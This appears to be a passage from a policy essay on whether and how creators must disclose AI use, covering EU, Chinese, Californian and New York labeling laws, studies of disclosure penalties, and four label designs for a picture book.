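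Production records help most when an artist is answering a false accusation. Tidal may consider information about how someone made a track when it reviews an appeal, and the Recording Academy can demand such information from entrants. A singer could supply the unedited takes, with their breaths and wrong notes, along with the project file from the mixing software. A cheat could fake these with generated takes, but that is more work than ticking a box. A witness from the session would be harder to invent.

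Such records are better evidence of who performed a song than of who wrote it. If a singer records an AI-generated melody, the takes are genuine but don't show where the melody came from. The Oscars have the same difficulty. A film crew can confirm that an actor was on set, but a screenwriter who retypes a chatbot's scene can produce dated drafts much like those of someone who wrote the scene unaided.

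## Should creators have to disclose AI use?

Streaming services and prize juries can set their own disclosure rules, and a creator who dislikes them can often take the work elsewhere. A law needs a better justification, because it applies to everyone and breaking it can lead to a fine. The new laws on AI content place most of their duties on AI developers, platforms and advertisers. Outside China, they require little of novelists, painters and songwriters.

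### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It separates providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them professionally. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a private person who posts a fake video isn't a deployer, but someone who regularly earns money from such videos is. A freelance illustrator who uses AI for work is therefore a deployer too.

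Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it, though readers and viewers don't see the marks. The European Commission's *Article 50* exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) published on July 20, correcting grammar needs no mark, but a rewrite that changes a text's style, structure and meaning does.

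Deployers have to inform the audience directly, but only about deep fakes and some informational text. A deep fake is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the guidelines, "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented woman can be a deep fake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. An AI-generated prairie behind real actors doesn't make a film a deep fake, but a fully AI-generated actor such as Tilly Norwood probably would.

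The duty is lighter when a deep fake belongs to an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The creator must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A voluntary code of practice, published by the European Commission (2026) in June, allows disclosure on a gallery's leaflet or entrance ticket, or on a disc's packaging. It also mentions end credits, although the law requires disclosure no later than the audience's first exposure to the content.

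It is unclear how much art these rules cover. The guidelines' examples of artistic deep fakes include AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's individual style, which need not involve a real event or voice. Jason Allen's picture of opera singers in space helmets looks like a painting of an imaginary scene, so it probably falls outside the definition. But under the guidelines, artworks are among the objects a deep fake can resemble, and how something was made is part of its authenticity. A regulator could therefore argue that an AI-generated image that passes for a photograph of a real oil painting is a deep fake.

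Deployers need to disclose AI use in text only if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under the guidelines, this duty does not cover AI-generated fantasy novels, but it does cover a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change if nobody competent has reviewed the book.

A publisher is exempt from the text duty if a person reviews the substance, including the facts, and a named person or company takes editorial responsibility. Checking the spelling isn't enough, and the exemption lapses if an AI system changes the substance after the editor approves it. The exemption doesn't depend on how much the AI wrote, so a newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it properly. This follows the publishers' view that what matters is who is responsible for a text, but readers who care whether AI wrote it aren't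 told.

Companies that sign the code of practice can show that they comply by following it, while others have to show it another way. Only providers whose systems were on the market before August 2 got a transition period, which gave them until December 2 to start marking their output. Deployers got no extra time, but they don't have to label content generated before August 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

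### China, California and New York

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, require more of individual creators. Providers must put a hidden label in the file's metadata and add a visible or audible label to many kinds of content that could confuse the public. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it. Platforms check the metadata and add their own notice, including a "suspected" label when they find only traces of AI. The measures contain no lighter rule for art, so an illustrator who posts AI-generated pictures of dragons has to declare them in China but probably not in the EU.

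California's AI Transparency Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure that is very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. On September 30 the state extended the law from generators with more than a million monthly users to publicly accessible generators of any size, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

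The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) requires large platforms to detect information about a file's origin and show it to users from January 2027. From 2028, new cameras and phones must embed this information by default, where technically feasible. A photographer falsely accused of using AI could then point to the camera's record. Neither requirement obliges artists to disclose AI use.

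New York's law took effect on June 9, 2026, and applies only to advertising, as Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital figure that is meant to look like a human performer but isn't recognizable as any real one. Advertisers must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer they know is in their advertisement. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

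The New York law exempts advertisements for films, games and other expressive works if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. An advertiser would have to disclose that Tilly Norwood is synthetic if the character sold shampoo, but not if it appeared in the trailer for a film it starred in. MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports that California's governor signed a disclosure law in September 2026, over the advertising industry's objection that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech".

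| Law | In force since | Who has to act | Must a painter disclose an AI-generated fantasy picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 | Providers and professional users | Usually not |
| China's labeling measures | September 1, 2025 | Providers, platforms and people who post content | Yes, when posting it online |
| California AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | Providers now, large platforms from 2027, camera makers from 2028 | No |
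| New York's synthetic performer law | June 9, 2026 | Advertisers | No |

### The case for a general duty

Someone who wants the law to require more from creators could argue from four premises:

1. Audiences care who or what made a work.
2. They often can't tell for themselves.
3. A creator who says nothing about AI use therefore misleads them.
4. A label corrects the mistake at an acceptable cost.

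Both the polls and most label experiments suggest that audiences care, although there is less sign of it in what people pay.

However, caring about something doesn't give people a right to know it. Many readers of *Spare* would have liked to know how much of it Moehringer wrote, yet few people think the law should require ghostwriters' names on covers. Supporters of mandatory disclosure need to explain why AI is different. One possible reason is that some people object to companies training models on artists' work without permission, and can't avoid the results unless they know which works involved AI. That is a respectable reason to disclose which system a creator used and how its makers trained it, but a weaker reason to disclose how much of a picture the system produced.

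The premise about detection is also mostly true today, as the tests with pictures, songs and poems showed. It may become less true online as AI providers mark their output and platforms begin to read the marks. But someone who buys a printed book or sees a picture in a gallery will still depend on the creator to say whether AI was used.

The claim that silence misleads is much weaker as a general rule, because silence about AI use misleads people only if it leaves them believing something false. Many music listeners, for example, take AI-generated tracks for human work. Memoir readers also reasonably expect that a person lived through the events and had some part in telling them. But few readers assume anything about whether a novelist used a chatbot to check commas, so a novelist who doesn't mention it misleads almost nobody.

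People's assumptions also change. Once players expect game studios to generate background scenery with AI, a studio that says nothing about its forests no longer misleads them. European law already allows for this, since an image counts as a deep fake only if its likely audience could take it for authentic. Staying silent about AI use is also different from lying about it. An illustrator who sells an AI-generated print as "hand-painted" misleads buyers regardless of what they would otherwise have assumed, and a law against false sales claims can address this without requiring everyone else to label their work.

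Whether a label corrects a false belief about how a picture was made depends on what it says and whether people notice it. A viewer who reads only "AI" may replace one false belief with another. In one disclosure experiment, which placed the statement beside the article being rated, only about 79% of participants correctly recalled whether they had seen one. People scrolling through pictures on a phone would probably do worse.

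The argument is therefore convincing where people reasonably expect a human being and would feel deceived to learn otherwise. Examples include a synthetic singer whom a record label presents as a real person and invented footage in a documentary. The argument doesn't justify a duty to disclose every use of AI in creative work.

### Honest creators pay while others stay silent

Disclosing AI use usually lowers a work's ratings, so creators who hide it can gain an advantage. Suppose 60 of 100 new picture books contain AI-generated illustrations, half of those carry a label, and readers assume every unlabeled book is human work. The labels reduce the number of books readers are wrong about from 60 to 30, but publishers who hid their use of AI now have an advantage over those who disclosed it. Readers may also trust unlabeled books more than before because they know labels exist.

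A legal duty to disclose could reduce this problem by making it risky to stay silent, but only if people who break it can be caught. Providers' marks will help with images, although a printed picture no longer carries its metadata. They help less with short texts, including many poems. According to the code of practice, current methods can watermark text with basic reliability only if it is at least 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 English words.

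Supporters of disclosure can also deny that the penalty is unfair. If buyers prefer wild salmon, a salmon farmer who has to label the fish as farmed has no right to the sales he would have made without the label. This is a good reply when buyers understand the label, but it is less persuasive when an illustrator spends a month on a picture and loses a sale because the buyer reads "AI" and assumes it took a minute.

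### One word for many practices

The label "Made with AI" could describe a novel that a chatbot spell-checked or one that it wrote. Raj's experiments suggest that readers make little distinction between such cases when the label is brief.

This objection applies to crude labels, not to disclosure itself. But more detailed labels create new borderline cases, as the music industry's rule about lead vocals shows. They also require creators to classify their own work, and two honest illustrators could easily classify the same process differently.

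A label could also lose its value by becoming too common. If nine in ten picture books carry it, readers learn very little from seeing it. Cautious publishers might make this worse by labeling everything, since they could be fined for omitting a required label but not for adding an unnecessary one.

Lawmakers can limit this by exempting minor uses, as the EU does for standard editing. The objection also conflicts somewhat with the worry that disclosure hurts honest creators. If AI use becomes so ordinary that readers ignore the label, they will also stop judging books less favorably for it. A rule could still hurt honest creators in its early years and give readers almost no information later.

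### Does disclosure cost some authors more than others?

Readers might hold AI use against some authors but not others. *Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,970 people, who all read the same human-written health news article. The supposed author's race (Asian, Black or White) and gender (man, woman or non-binary) varied between versions, and half of the versions included a statement that the author had used AI tools to help create the article. Participants rated the article's trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and quality, and how likely they were to share it.

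Disclosing AI assistance lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers found no reliable difference in this drop by the author's race or gender.

That doesn't establish that the burden is equal. The experiment had about 330 people for each combination of race and disclosure. Assuming ratings had a standard deviation of one point, it could reliably detect a gap between two racial groups' penalties only if the gap was about 0.3 points or more, at least twice the average penalty. Only 53% of participants correctly recalled the author's race and gender and whether there was a disclosure, which would have made any difference even harder to find.

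Cheong and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rate the article 1,260 times each. Disclosure lowered GPT-4o-mini's ratings by 0.11 points and Qwen's by 0.13. Unlike the human participants' ratings, the models' ratings varied with the author's race or gender. Without a disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.14 points higher than Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.13 points higher than men. These advantages largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI use.

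With these two models, disclosure therefore lowered the favored authors' ratings more, but it mainly removed their advantage and didn't leave them clearly behind anyone else. Cheong and colleagues suggest that training had made the models overcorrect in favor of marginalized groups, but their experiment can't confirm this. Repeated ratings from one model also aren't equivalent to the opinions of 1,260 different people, and both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The result is a reason to test any model that screens manuscripts, but it can't show how current models would treat novelists.

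Disclosure can also burden people in ways this experiment didn't cover. A writer with a disability may depend on software that others use for convenience. The EU guidelines partly address this problem by exempting providers from marking output that only conveys a disabled person's own message through assistive technology, such as speech in a synthetic version of that person's voice. The exemption wouldn't cover a dyslexic novelist who uses a chatbot to restructure chapters, because the chatbot changes the text's substance. Such a novelist might have to either accept lower ratings or explain a disability to strangers.

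### Four labels for the same book

Suppose an illustrator makes a picture book about a fox who keeps a lighthouse. She writes the story herself and has a chatbot correct the grammar. She draws every scene in pencil, uses an image generator to turn the drawings into full-color paintings, rejects most of the results and repaints the faces in the rest. EU law almost certainly doesn't require her to tell readers that she used AI, because nobody would mistake the pictures for real scenes. If she wants to tell them anyway, or if a future law requires it, she has four main options.

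| Design | What the book might say | What a reader learns | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary label | "Made with AI" | AI had some part in the book | Whether it wrote the story, painted the pictures or corrected commas |
| Graded label | "Text: AI-corrected. Pictures: AI-modified." | Roughly what AI did to each part | How much the illustrator drew, chose and repainted |
| Process description | "I drew each scene in pencil. An image generator painted it, and I repainted the faces." | Who did what | Whether the account is true and complete |
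| Human-made mark | "Human-written story" | A person wrote the text | How she made the pictures |

A yes-or-no label for AI use is the cheapest to print and the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to find out whether the creator used AI at all. But if Raj's results for prose also hold for picture books, readers will mark down a book made with some AI help about as much as one that AI generated alone.

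One of the EU's free icons has only the letters "AI", while the others add "generated" or "modified" to indicate the extent of AI use. In user tests in several EU countries, people noticed all the designs easily, but the versions with an explanatory word were more noticeable and clearer. That supports using words instead of a bare symbol, but it doesn't show that readers would correctly guess what the illustrator did. Her pictures are also hard to classify, because the generator modified her drawings but also supplied most of the color and texture.

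A single grade for the whole book would be worse, because it would have to combine a human-written story with largely machine-painted pictures. Readers may also struggle to interpret a grade without seeing the rest of the scale, as when a parent in a bookshop sees "level 3" on one cover.

Döring's and Messer's experiments make the process description the best-supported of the four options for a creator who did a lot of the work. It is also the only one that could stop readers from assuming that she typed one line and kept the result. But she writes the description herself. "I repainted the faces" could mean three weeks of work or ten minutes, and a dishonest illustrator could copy the sentence. Many buyers also won't read the description.

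A human-made mark would do little for this book. Her story might qualify for the Authors Guild's certification, but on the cover of a picture book, the mark could easily lead a parent to believe that she painted the pictures too. It would be more useful to a competitor who paints everything by hand. The mark also remains informative if most books involve AI, and only creators who expect to benefit from it have to prove how they made their work. Some evidence suggests that people value work more when it is labeled human-made, but researchers supplied those labels, and participants had little reason to doubt them. Readers can infer almost nothing from a missing mark, since the author could have used AI or simply never applied.

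The illustrator would probably do best to put a short label on the cover and a description inside. The EU code encourages something similar for deep fakes, an icon with a second layer of detail on what the AI changed. However, a law requiring this for every book would be hard to enforce, because an inspector could perhaps establish that she used an image generator but not how many of its paintings she rejected. A law covering all creative work would therefore tend toward the binary label, which gives readers the least information. That is a good reason to keep the legal duty narrow and leave fuller descriptions to creators, publishers and shops.

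Researchers could compare the four designs by giving randomly chosen groups the same book with different labels, then asking them who wrote the story, who drew the scenes and how long the pictures took. Most label experiments have measured how much people like a work, but the effect on ratings isn't enough to judge a disclosure rule. If the purpose is to stop people from being misled, the better measure is how many readers answer correctly.
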